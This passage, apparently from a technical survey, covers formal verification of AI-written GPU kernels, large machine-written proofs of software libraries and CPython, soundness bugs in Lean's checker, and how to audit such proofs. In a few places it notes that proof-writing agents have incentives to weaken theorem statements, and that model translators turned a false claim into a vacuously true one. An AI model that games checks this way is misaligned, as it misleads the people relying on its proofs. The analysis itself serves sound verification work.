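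LPG relaxes the check only when Alive2 runs out of time on 64-bit numbers. It then tries the same rule on 32-bit numbers, then 16-bit and so on, and accepts the result at the first size for which Alive2 finishes. This is usually good evidence, but a rule can hold at one size and fail at a larger one. For example, every 8-bit number has at most eight 1s in binary, but the 16-bit number 65,535 has sixteen. A developer who wants a guarantee for 64-bit code should therefore treat a rule that passed only at a smaller size as tested, and keep looking for a proof at the full size.

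## Proving GPU kernels correct

GPU kernels are the strongest case for proving machine-written programs correct. They have loops, memory and floating-point numbers, which most superoptimizer checks struggle with, and they run on thousands of threads. But each kernel comes with a reference implementation, and kernels for machine learning are regular enough that a checker avoids much of the usual difficulty.

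### What a proof has to show

To prove a GPU kernel correct, a developer must show that no two threads race, that no thread reads or writes memory outside the kernel's arrays, and that the output equals the reference implementation's on every allowed input. Races have to be ruled out before outputs are compared, because a kernel with a race may return different outputs on different runs. Memory safety needs its own proof because a stray write can corrupt other data and still leave the kernel's output correct.

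Developers usually tune a machine-learning kernel for tensors (arrays of numbers) of one size. That fixes how many times each loop runs, so a checker can write out every pass, whereas Alive2 has to stop after a limited number. The addresses a thread uses normally depend on the thread's number and the loop counter, not on the data, so a checker can work out whether two accesses touch the same cell instead of considering both possibilities.

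In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 59.5% of 2,770 GPU programs had memory accesses of this kind. They expect the share to be higher for matrix multiplication and the other operations that dominate machine learning. Kernels that find the largest entries in a list are an exception, because each comparison between two entries determines what the kernel does next.

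### Random tests in a finite field

Mirage, a superoptimizer for machine-learning programs, uses random tests that give a much stronger guarantee than KernelBench's. It does the arithmetic in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for a prime *p*, with results wrapping around at *p*. This arithmetic has no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the total and the test needs no tolerance.

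The guarantee comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If two programs only add and multiply, the difference between their outputs is a polynomial in the inputs. Let *d* be its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. If the polynomial isn't identically zero, random inputs make it zero with probability at most *d*/*p*.

Suppose the reference computes (*x* + *y*)² and a candidate computes *x*² + *y*². The difference is 2*xy*, which has degree 2. A test with random inputs misses the error when this difference is zero modulo *p*. With *p* = 101, that happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or 1.970%, just under the bound of 2/101 (1.980%). With *p* = 2,147,483,647, the bound is below one in a billion, and a second independent test brings it below one in a billion billion. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two inputs, so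 its degree is 2 however large the matrices are. A single test on random matrices can therefore make it nearly certain that a matrix kernel's formula is correct.

A program can pass a million ordinary tests and still contain one planted wrong answer. But a low-degree polynomial that is wrong anywhere is wrong almost everywhere, so random inputs are very likely to expose the error. For this to work, the checker must know that the program only adds and multiplies, and the program's author must not know the random inputs in advance. The choice of prime also matters, since AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme would pass every test with *p* = 2 and still be wrong for ordinary numbers.

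Many kernels also compute exponentials. For these, Mirage uses a second prime, *q*, that divides *p* − 1, and replaces *e* with a number whose powers repeat after *q* steps. With *p* = 7 and *q* = 3, the number 2 works, because its powers repeat as 2, 4, 1. Exponents wrap around at 3, and the rule that 2^(*a* + *b*) equals 2^*a* × 2^*b* still holds, so a candidate that relies on this rule passes.

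The bound *d*/*p* doesn't cover exponentials, so they need a separate argument, and Driscoll and colleagues object that Mirage's procedure for them lacks a proof of soundness. A finite field also has no order, so it can't represent the maximum operation that ReLU and many other kernels need. Mirage checks a high-level description of the computation rather than the finished kernel's instructions, so its test would not reveal a missing barrier.

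### Running both kernels on symbols

Volta, a tool that Driscoll and colleagues built, reads the instructions of two kernels in PTX, the lowest-level language that Nvidia documents for its GPUs, and runs each kernel with symbols in place of numbers. Each output is then an expression in the input symbols, and Volta tries to prove that the two kernels' expressions are equal.

Their main example is softmax. For four inputs, the plain version uses four threads. Thread *i* computes *e*^(*x*ᵢ) and stores it in shared memory. After a barrier, each thread adds up all four stored values and divides its own by the total. The first output is

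*y*₀ = *e*^(*x*₀) / *S*, where *S* = *e*^(*x*₀) + *e*^(*x*₁) + *e*^(*x*₂) + *e*^(*x*₃).

Fast kernels for language models use online softmax, which reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a running maximum and a running total. Whenever the maximum changes, the kernel rescales the total to match. Let *M*₁ be the larger of *x*₀ and *x*₁, let *M*₂ be the larger of *M*₁ and *x*₂, and let *M*₃ be the larger of *M*₂ and *x*₃. The final total is

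*D* = ((*e*^(*x*₀ − *M*₁) + *e*^(*x*₁ − *M*₁)) *e*^(*M*₁ − *M*₂) + *e*^(*x*₂ − *M*₂)) *e*^(*M*₂ − *M*₃) + *e*^(*x*₃ − *M*₃),

and the first output is *e*^(*x*₀ − *M*₃) / *D*.

The two formulas look quite different, but multiplying out the brackets shows that they agree. The term for *x*₀ becomes

*e*^(*x*₀ − *M*₁) × *e*^(*M*₁ − *M*₂) × *e*^(*M*₂ − *M*₃) = *e*^(*x*₀ − *M*₃),

because *M*₁ and *M*₂ cancel. The other terms simplify in the same way, so *D* = *S* × *e*^(−*M*₃). The output has the factor *e*^(−*M*₃) above and below the line, and without it the output is *e*^(*x*₀) / *S*, as in the plain version.

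Volta decides such questions by rewriting the difference between the outputs as a sum of terms, each a polynomial times an exponential, with a different exponent in every term. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero everywhere only if all its polynomials are zero. Roughly, the argument is to divide the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. Every other term then approaches zero as the input grows, so the remaining polynomial must too, and only the zero polynomial does. Repeating the argument removes the terms one by one. The theorem doesn't cover exponentials inside other exponentials, and Volta handles maximums with rules outside the formal proof.

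### Every order in which threads can run

Volta runs the threads in only one order, running thread 0 until it reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on. A GPU may run them in any other order. If each line of the plain softmax counts as one step, the four threads can run the part after the barrier in about 2.3 trillion orders.

Driscoll and colleagues show that checking one order is enough. If two neighbouring steps belong to different threads and don't conflict over a memory cell, swapping them doesn't change the result. When no steps conflict, repeated swaps can turn any order into any other, so every order gives the same expressions. This property is called confluence, and they proved it in the proof assistant Agda for a simplified GPU language. If two steps do conflict, Volta rejects the kernel.

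Volta finds conflicts by recording which thread has read or written each cell since the threads last synchronized at a barrier. Without the barrier in softmax, thread 0 would read the cell meant for *e*^(*x*₁) before thread 1 had written it. Volta would detect this conflict when it reached thread 1's write. Every race it reports in this way can occur under some real schedule.

Older race checkers don't compare outputs, and most support only barriers for a whole block of threads. Tensor Core instructions synchronize only one group of 32 threads, which breaks the assumptions behind many of those tools. FaialAA, a leading race checker, also gives a false alarm when each thread stores its own number in memory, reads it back and uses it as an address. Volta tracks the stored value and accepts the code. But FaialAA can check kernels whose addresses depend on unknown data, which Volta doesn't support.

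Volta took under three minutes to check each pair of kernels in the evaluation. It proved that a convolution kernel written by a language model, which ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch, matched a simple reference. It also found races in three of the seven kernels from a well-known Nvidia tutorial. Those three rely on the 32 threads of a group always running in step, which Nvidia stopped guaranteeing years ago.

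In another case, Volta rejected a kernel in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 numbers. On three generations of GPU, the extra reads returned zeros without a crash, and Nvidia's own checking tool could miss the error. The kernel didn't use the extra values, so its output was right on those GPUs, but later GPUs may not handle the reads the same way.

### What Volta assumes

Volta requires a fixed number of threads, fixed tensor sizes, and branches and addresses that it can determine without the data. It checks these conditions and rejects any kernel that violates them. Volta also makes two other assumptions that are less safe.

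A kernel usually runs as many blocks of threads, each of which computes one tile of the output. Volta compares only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. That is usually reasonable for code written in good faith, but a malicious author could write a kernel that gives wrong answers only in its second block, and Volta would accept it. Checking every block would catch such errors, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that it might take too much computation for very large models.

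Volta also treats the numbers as exact, so it proves the plain and online softmax kernels equal even though the plain one fails on some inputs. If all four inputs are 100, for example, *e*^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The plain kernel gets infinity for each exponential and divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN, the marker for an undefined result. The online kernel subtracts the maximum first and correctly returns 0.25 for each output.

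The algebra doesn't require *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ to be maximums, because they cancel whatever their values are. A kernel that mistakenly subtracted the minimum would compute the same function over exact numbers, but it would overflow on ordinary inputs such as 0 and 100.

### Contracts that a language model writes

In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025), a language model adds annotations to a kernel, including a contract that specifies what must be true before the kernel starts and what will be true when it ends. VerCors, an existing verifier, then uses an SMT solver to check the kernel against the annotations.

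VerCors rules out races by tracking permissions. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a cell and any fraction above zero to read it, and the permissions for a cell can never add up to more than 1. Two threads therefore can't both write to a cell between barriers, and one can't read it while another may write to it. In a matrix kernel, for example, every thread can have a fractional permission for every input cell, while each output cell's full permission belongs to one thread.

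The model's annotations established memory safety and freedom from races for 74 of 100 kernels from KernelBench, taking about three minutes each on average. In 17 cases the solver failed for reasons that had little to do with the kernel. For example, removing two harmless terms from a sum could make a failed proof succeed. Because VerCors's language is unusual, the model verified no kernels without worked examples and a guide that it updated from its own successes.

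One of the motivating examples is a kernel by GPT-4.1 in which each thread handles four numbers, and the first thread in each block also checks for any left over at the end. If the length isn't a multiple of four, threads from different blocks can write to the same cell. The kernel passed its tests, and Nvidia's race detector didn't find the error. In the code as printed, though, the collision can happen only if blocks have one or two threads, far fewer than developers normally use, and both threads write the same value.

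In this example, the model may write a contract that requires 256 threads per block, which rules out the race without fixing the kernel. The proof would be valid, but the developer would have to make sure that nobody launched the kernel with smaller blocks. Chatterjee and colleagues ask the model for the weakest conditions that work but don't check that its conditions are the weakest.

Proving the output correct was much harder. A fixed program first translates the PyTorch reference into Rocq. A language model writes another version of the same function in Rocq, proves the two equal, and turns the result into an annotation for the kernel. VerCors then checks the kernel against that annotation. This worked fully for 14 of the 100 kernels and partly for three more. All 14 compute each output number independently.

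Only a manual check ensures that the annotation matches the Rocq version. In Chatterjee and colleagues' ReLU example, the Rocq proof concerns (*x* + |*x*|)/2, which equals ReLU. The kernel and its annotation both have *x* + |*x*|/2 instead, which gives 3 rather than 2 for an input of 2. VerCors could accept the kernel because it does what the annotation requires. This may be a slip in the printed example, but the last step allows this kind of mistake.

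### A model of the machine that comes first

LARK, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2026, keeps the agents that work on a kernel from writing the theorem about it. People settle the definition of the machine before any kernel arrives. Fixed code then reads the kernel and generates the theorem from the list of inputs and outputs that the task's tests already use. For each kernel, agents write only proofs and intermediate steps, all of which Lean checks. Agents also wrote the Lean version of the PyTorch reference. Zhang and colleagues tested it against the original before any kernel arrived, but no proof covers it.

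The machine model describes the registers, the memory and the effect of each instruction. Zhang and colleagues ran the instructions on real GPUs with random inputs and compared the results with their definitions. This revealed that they had defined one instruction as *e*^*x* when it computes 2^*x*. LARK also guards against misreading a kernel by converting its internal version back to text and requiring every byte to match the original.

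For each kernel, the proof has three stages:

1. Lean checks that no two threads conflict between barriers. LARK can then treat the threads as if they ran one after another.
2. An agent rewrites the long list of instructions as a shorter program with explicit loops, and proves that the two versions do the same thing.
3. An agent proves that the shorter program computes the same function as the PyTorch reference.

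The shorter program makes proof by induction practical. The matrix kernel from the start of this account computes each output entry as a sum of 256 products, adding 16 of them in each pass of its loop. The proof shows that after *j* passes, the running total equals the sum of the first 16*j* products. This is true at the start, when the total is zero, and each pass keeps it true. After 16 passes, the total is therefore the full sum.

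GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 basic kernels in PTX, 10 in AMD's language HIP and 9 in Nvidia's CUDA. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all five kernels that combine several operations, including attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. In the failed PTX and CUDA runs on the two hardest kernels, the theorem was true, but the agents couldn't finish the proof. GLM 5.3 spent about $73 for each basic PTX or CUDA kernel it certified. That is trivial for a kernel that will run billions of times, but a lot to spend on each candidate in a search that produces thousands.

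To test LARK, Zhang and colleagues made one harmful change to each of 42 copies of verified kernels, such as removing a barrier or altering a loop's limit. LARK rejected all 42. Ten failed because of a specific race between two threads, and in 18 cases the analysis found that the kernel computed a different function.

They also tested LARK on ten kernels from software used to train and run language models. LARK verified nine and found a data race in the tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c. One thread reads an output cell that another thread may be writing at the same time. The kernel then discards the value, so the race doesn't affect the output and no comparison of outputs could have exposed it. LARK rejects even harmless races because its method for comparing outputs depends on the kernel having no races.

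The nine successful proofs apply to adapted versions of the kernels. Zhang and colleagues had to make these adaptations first, and nine of the ten changed the code's meaning in some way, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. LARK's model also assumes the GPU has unlimited memory, so a kernel could write beyond the space that the surrounding program has reserved and still receive a certificate. A developer who wants all three guarantees has to establish this part of memory safety another way.

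### Proofs about rounded numbers

Volta and LARK both make their comparisons in exact arithmetic, which a hostile kernel author could exploit. Suppose a kernel should return *y* but instead returns (*y* + *x*²) − *x*². The two are equal in exact arithmetic, so a proof would accept the kernel. In 32-bit arithmetic, if *x* is 10,000 and *y* is 1, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the kernel returns 0. For *x* between 0 and 1 the rounding error is tiny, so many tests, including those that use KernelBench's usual inputs, would also accept the kernel.

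Kernels that weren't written to cheat can have the same fault. Tests showed that the variance kernel in KernelBench-Verified lost accuracy on larger inputs, which a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would have missed.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (October 2026), Browne, Lee and Salvi tried to include rounding in the proof itself. Fixed programs translate both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA kernel into Lean. The proof must show that the two give the same 32-bit floating-point result for every input, including infinities and NaN. VerCors separately checks the kernel for races and illegal memory access. A model had up to five valid attempts at each of 30 KernelBench problems.

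| Problems passed, out of 30 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Same output as the reference | 30 | 18 |
| No races or illegal memory access | 23 | 23 |
| Both, for the same kernel | 22 | 11 |

The 30 out of 30 result is weaker than it appears, because the translation into Lean replaces the kernel with a sequential program, on the assumption that the two behave the same. If VerCors hasn't ruled out races, the proof may not apply to the real kernel. The relevant figure for a developer is therefore 22. On one problem, Opus 5 passed each check in at least one attempt, but no single kernel passed both.

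The other seven kernels may still have been safe. In one matrix multiplication, VerCors couldn't confirm that the reads stayed inside the arrays until the model added the arrays' sizes to the annotations, leaving the kernel's code unchanged.

Opus 5 also had trouble with a kernel that multiplies matrices and then applies ReLU. For the ReLU step, its code returned 0 if a number was less than 0 and otherwise returned the number itself. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0.0 and −0.0, which count as equal in comparisons. Since −0.0 isn't less than 0, the kernel returned −0.0 where the reference returns +0.0, and Lean couldn't prove the two equal. An ordinary test would treat the outputs as identical. The difference can affect later calculations, since 1 divided by −0.0 is minus infinity and 1 divided by +0.0 is plus infinity, but few users would notice.

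After three attempts with this error, Opus 5 wrote a version that returned 0 for every number less than or equal to 0. This version was correct for every input, but the proof still failed because the automated tools couldn't show that code written this way matched the reference. A later version passed.

GPT-5.6 Terra made a more serious mistake in softmax, and repeated it in all five attempts. Its kernels found the largest number with a standard CUDA function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference passes NaN on. A NaN usually means something went wrong earlier, and a kernel that drops it can hide the fault.

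### Exponentials without a definition

The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies the exact result of addition and multiplication, but it doesn't require every machine to round an exponential the same way. Browne, Lee and Salvi therefore treat exp as an unknown function, as STOKE treats 64-bit multiplication. The proof may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs.

Treating exp as an unknown function is enough to verify a kernel for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). The kernel and the reference both apply exp to −*x*, add 1 and divide, so they agree whatever exp does. This treatment can also expose a substituted function. GPT-5.6 Terra once replaced CUDA's standard exponential with a faster, less accurate one. Lean treated the replacement as a different unknown function, so the proof failed.

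The proof doesn't establish that the two programs compute the same values for the exponential. A reference running on a CPU and a kernel running on a GPU may round differently and produce different outputs. The proof also doesn't show that either result is close to the true exponential. If both programs called a faulty library function that returned 7 for every input, the theorem would still hold.

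The method also can't prove that online softmax matches the plain version, because the proof relies on *e*^(*a* + *b*) = *e*^*a* × *e*^*b*, which rounding can make false. It has the same difficulty with reordered sums, because the specification fixes the order of addition. Requiring exactly the same rounded result rules out many of the changes that make kernels fast, though Browne, Lee and Salvi say they weren't trying to produce fast kernels.

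A compromise would be to prove that the rounding error always stays below some limit. Tools for this exist, but Driscoll and colleagues point out that when a kernel reorders a long sum, contrived inputs can make the worst-case error enormous. A bound that covers those inputs is too loose to be much use for ordinary data. To get a useful bound, the developer would have to restrict the inputs and enforce that restriction in the running system.

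### How the systems compare

| System | Reference | Arithmetic | Races | Translation of the kernel | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | The original tensor program | Random tests in finite fields | Not checked | None; the test uses a high-level description | The step from description to kernel, and a small chance of error |
| Volta | Another GPU kernel | Exact real numbers | Checked for every thread order in the first block | Fixed program | Volta's own code, the reference kernel, and the other blocks |
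| ProofWright | PyTorch program | Integers or exact real numbers | VerCors | VerCors reads the kernel; a language model writes the annotations | VerCors, its solver, and a manual check of the annotations |
| LARK | PyTorch program | Exact real numbers | Proved in Lean | Fixed program, with a check against the original text | The machine model, the Lean version of PyTorch, and Lean |
| Browne, Lee and Salvi | PyTorch program | 32-bit floating point | VerCors | Fixed program for a small part of CUDA | The translators, VerCors, the solvers, and matching exponentials |

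Volta and LARK are both good tools for checking the matrix kernel with the missing barrier. Volta is fast and needs no language model, but it requires a trusted reference kernel in PTX. LARK takes more resources but works directly from the PyTorch program. It relies on many trusted parts, but these are the same for every kernel in a given language, so people can examine them once. One of them is a standard theorem that race-free threads give the same result in any order, which LARK takes from the literature without proving it in Lean. Volta's confluence proof, written in Agda, establishes a similar result.

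Code that passes these checks can still be fast. Zhang and colleagues timed 17 PTX kernels, 15 of which LARK had verified, and found them on average 2.6 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler. However, the inputs were small and each kernel ran for only a few millionths of a second, so the speedup may not hold for larger inputs.

Volta, LARK and VerCors often can't verify the fastest kernels, because they don't yet support the instructions that let recent Nvidia GPUs copy data and multiply matrices in the background while threads do other work. Nvidia's own library uses these instructions to multiply batches of matrices, and in the LARK benchmark it ran 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel and 2.3 times as fast as the CUDA kernel. Zhang and colleagues expect to support such instructions by adding definitions and ways to generate the proofs they need. Until then, a developer may have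 to accept a slower kernel to get a proof.

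## Machine-written proofs and what must still be trusted

A GPU kernel may be a few hundred lines long, but most software people want to trust is much longer. Proofs about longer programs used to be rare. The best-known one covers seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C, and shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that experts spent years on that specification. In 2026, language models began producing proofs about widely used software in weeks. These proofs are far too long for anyone to read, so their value depends on the parts that people still have to trust.

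### From kernels to whole libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its collaborator, a company called Theorem, took tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project in which small test programs run a library on generated inputs to check for crashes. They restated these tests as theorems about every input up to a size limit.

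According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 of these test programs and have the following form:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.*

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepted them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 14 times as long as Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The project took a few weeks.

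The attempt also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the XML reader libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Claude patched bugs as it went, so some theorems hold only for the patched code. It couldn't prove every target, and Anthropic released the specifications of the unproved ones.

"Exits normally" describes only part of correct behavior, so a file reader that returned an empty result for every file would satisfy it. The theorems also don't cover functions that the tests never call. seL4's proof is much stronger in this respect, because it covers everything the code is supposed to do.

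The theorems also cover only a narrow setting. Each concerns a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The program is statically linked, meaning all the library code it uses is built into one file. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, so the program loads shared code when it starts. A proof about one compiled file doesn't carry over to another, even if both come from the same source.

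The security firm Zellic is working on x86, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates how much harder that is. Before a program's own code begins, the standard Linux library glibc does some setup, which includes calling a function that compares two pieces of text. A simple RISC-V version of this function has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. The version that glibc picked for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

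Zellic's theorem covers one program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the program's own code must end in a specified way. A run may instead crash during setup, though the theorem limits what it can do before crashing. The proof assumes the exact processor model of the developers' test machine. On a different processor, glibc might choose another version of the comparison function, which the proof doesn't cover.

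Google DeepMind has proved much more about software than that it doesn't crash. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes applying a system of AI agents to libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that later messages become secret again after a break-in. The proofs concern the unmodified code, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. They contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

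Proof therefore scales past small kernels. It is much easier to apply when the code already exists and the property is either simple or one that experts have long agreed on, as with Signal.

### A formal copy of Python

Proofs about compiled code use the same processor model for every program. Many projects instead translate each program into a proof assistant's language and prove properties of the translation. Those proofs apply to the original program only if the translation is faithful, which a proof checker can't verify.

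Anthropic's project produced a new interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences in the remaining 850 or so turned out to be known edge cases. The proof couldn't have ruled them out, because it shows only that the interpreter matches the description, not that it matches CPython.

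Python has a manual but no exact written definition. In practice, the language is whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, in four steps:

1. An agent rewrites a function in Lean, line by line, including its error messages.
2. The agent runs the copy and the real function on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. Any disagreement means that the copy is wrong.
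3. The agent states something that should always be true of the function and proves it, or proves that it is false.
4. A second agent compares the work with the original and tries to break it.

One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For a positive step, it computes 1 + (*hi* − 1 − *lo*)/*step*, rounding the division down. Counting from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code uses 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around, and the Lean copy reproduces the wrapping. A copy that used ordinary whole numbers would be simpler and would give the same results on all everyday inputs, but a proof about it couldn't rule out overflow in the C code on huge ranges.

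The agents' first proofs were valid, but most were of little use. When Andrews and Zhang asked for at least one theorem about every function, a separate review rejected more than half of the work it examined. For example, an agent could prove that if the range function returns a number, the number is at least zero. But this is also true of a function that always crashes, or one that returns 0 for very large ranges. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem. In the file that implements Python's types, it accepted none of the 142 functions in the first round and 135 by the fifth.

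A good theorem with a valid proof can still be wrong about Python. The copy of the JSON encoder assumed that memory requests always succeed, so a statement proved about the copy fails in the real program when a string is enormous. Andrews and Zhang caught several such cases by running the accepted statements against real Python, and they withdrew everything that relied on them. In one file, the number of accepted functions fell from 34 to 29 in a single round.

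So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers about 16% of CPython. It has produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern ordinary Python code that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The project is clearly good at finding bugs, but it guarantees less than a reader might infer from the number of theorems, because only tests and a language model's review link the theorems to the real program.

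Without such tests, a translation can be almost unrelated to the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned more or less the model printed in the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying method. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading language models, such translations scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

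Tolmach and Klaus would rather have a fixed program do the translating, as LARK does for kernels. A fixed translator can also be wrong, but its developers can correct a faulty rule permanently, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Someone who accepts a program because of a proof has to trust the proof checker, the axioms, the definitions, the statement being proved, the model of the machine and the machine itself. People long considered the checker the safest of these. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected it to be "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. He therefore thought it didn't matter if a language model made things up while writing a proof, because the checker would reject an invalid proof and the model would have to try again.

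Lean's checker had several soundness bugs in the following year, some of them found with AI's help. On 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file, and a malicious program could use this bug to make the checker accept any theorem. Such a program could already subvert the checker in cruder ways, because it ran in the same process. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

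The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders for unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it. The checker had mishandled certain data types that contain themselves inside other types, as a tree contains a list of smaller trees. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of *False*, the statement that is never true. Anything follows from *False*, so the checker would have accepted any theorem. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

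Lean (2026) warned that this bug could be exploited even through Comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but it had a different one, since repaired, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both bugs and get past both checkers. Later, Lean's developers fixed another bug in their own checker and found that nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof that exploited it.

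A second checker therefore protects better against accidents than against an author who is looking for bugs. The neural network that Shypula and colleagues trained also produced incorrect programs that two checkers accepted. A checker that has itself been proved sound offers better protection. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, says in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two such checkers now exist and a third is on the way. Some checker must still accept the soundness proof, but that checker has to be right only once.

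These bugs don't make proof checkers a weak point in ordinary use. Finding each one took a deliberate search, by a person or by an AI directed to help, and the developers fixed it quickly. Anyone who kept the old proofs could then rerun them on the corrected version, whereas people can't redo a human review of millions of lines in the same way.

### Auditing a proof that nobody has read

"Lean checked it" can mean several things, especially if an AI wrote the file. OpenAI's release in October 2026 contained 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena recommends questions to ask before believing that the code proves the paper.

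The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. One of OpenAI's papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. But the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is a corollary from the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture.

Someone then has to run the code. Xena's author opened Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. Therefore, only people with access to expensive hardware can independently check the largest proofs.

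Even after a successful run, an auditor must check what the proof assumes. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, so an author could add the theorem itself as one. The placeholder for unfinished steps also counts as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so the auditor only has to compare that list with Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its proof uses only those three, and that a comparator matched its statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

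Auditors shouldn't rely on the check marks in Lean's editor. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and the proof checker was sound in this case. If a file comes from an unknown author, it is safer to recheck the exported proof with a separate program, as Comparator does.

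Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found no hidden axioms or similar tricks in Claude's work. When a mistake in the definitions had made a theorem too weak, Claude sometimes proved the stronger version anyway. However, this is one company's experience with one model. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, much as a kernel writer rewarded for speed has an incentive to skip the work.

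### True theorems about something else

The proof checker can't detect a statement that means something other than its author intended. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of language models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The model's Lean version was

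*for every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.*

No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the condition is never met. That makes the statement true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The model had turned a false claim into a true one by adding two words about *x*. All the specially trained translators in the test made this kind of change, and those that were best at translating correct statements made it most often.

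The error is in the translation, not the theorem, so someone who reads only the English version will believe a claim that nobody has proved.

Translation errors are common. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier study, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of grammatically valid machine-written Lean statements failed a check of their meaning. In a more recent study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% of its translations were faithful. Using language models to judge specifications only partly solves this, since they missed a quarter of the failures in a test on program specifications.

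Some of the mistakes are easy to overlook. Succinct found that Claude kept swapping "for every" and "there is". "There is a key that opens every lock" is a much stronger claim than "for every lock there is a key that opens it", yet the two formulas contain the same symbols in a different order. Claude also defined attackers who were too weak, because they lacked information that a real attacker would have had by that stage. A theorem that no attacker succeeds then covers fewer attacks, though it sounds just as reassuring. Succinct now advises people to write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

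In mathematics, a proof is some evidence that the definitions it uses are right. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every basic building block of a large family of symmetries. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions, and thought the best evidence for them was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem. A mistake in the definition of one group on the list would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

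This reasoning is much less useful for software. A mathematician usually starts from an exact claim that is hard to satisfy by accident, but a security theorem often gets easier to prove when its definitions are wrong, as with Succinct's weak attackers. A developer can look for such errors by deliberately breaking the program and checking that the proof fails, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 42 altered kernels.

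### The machine under the proof

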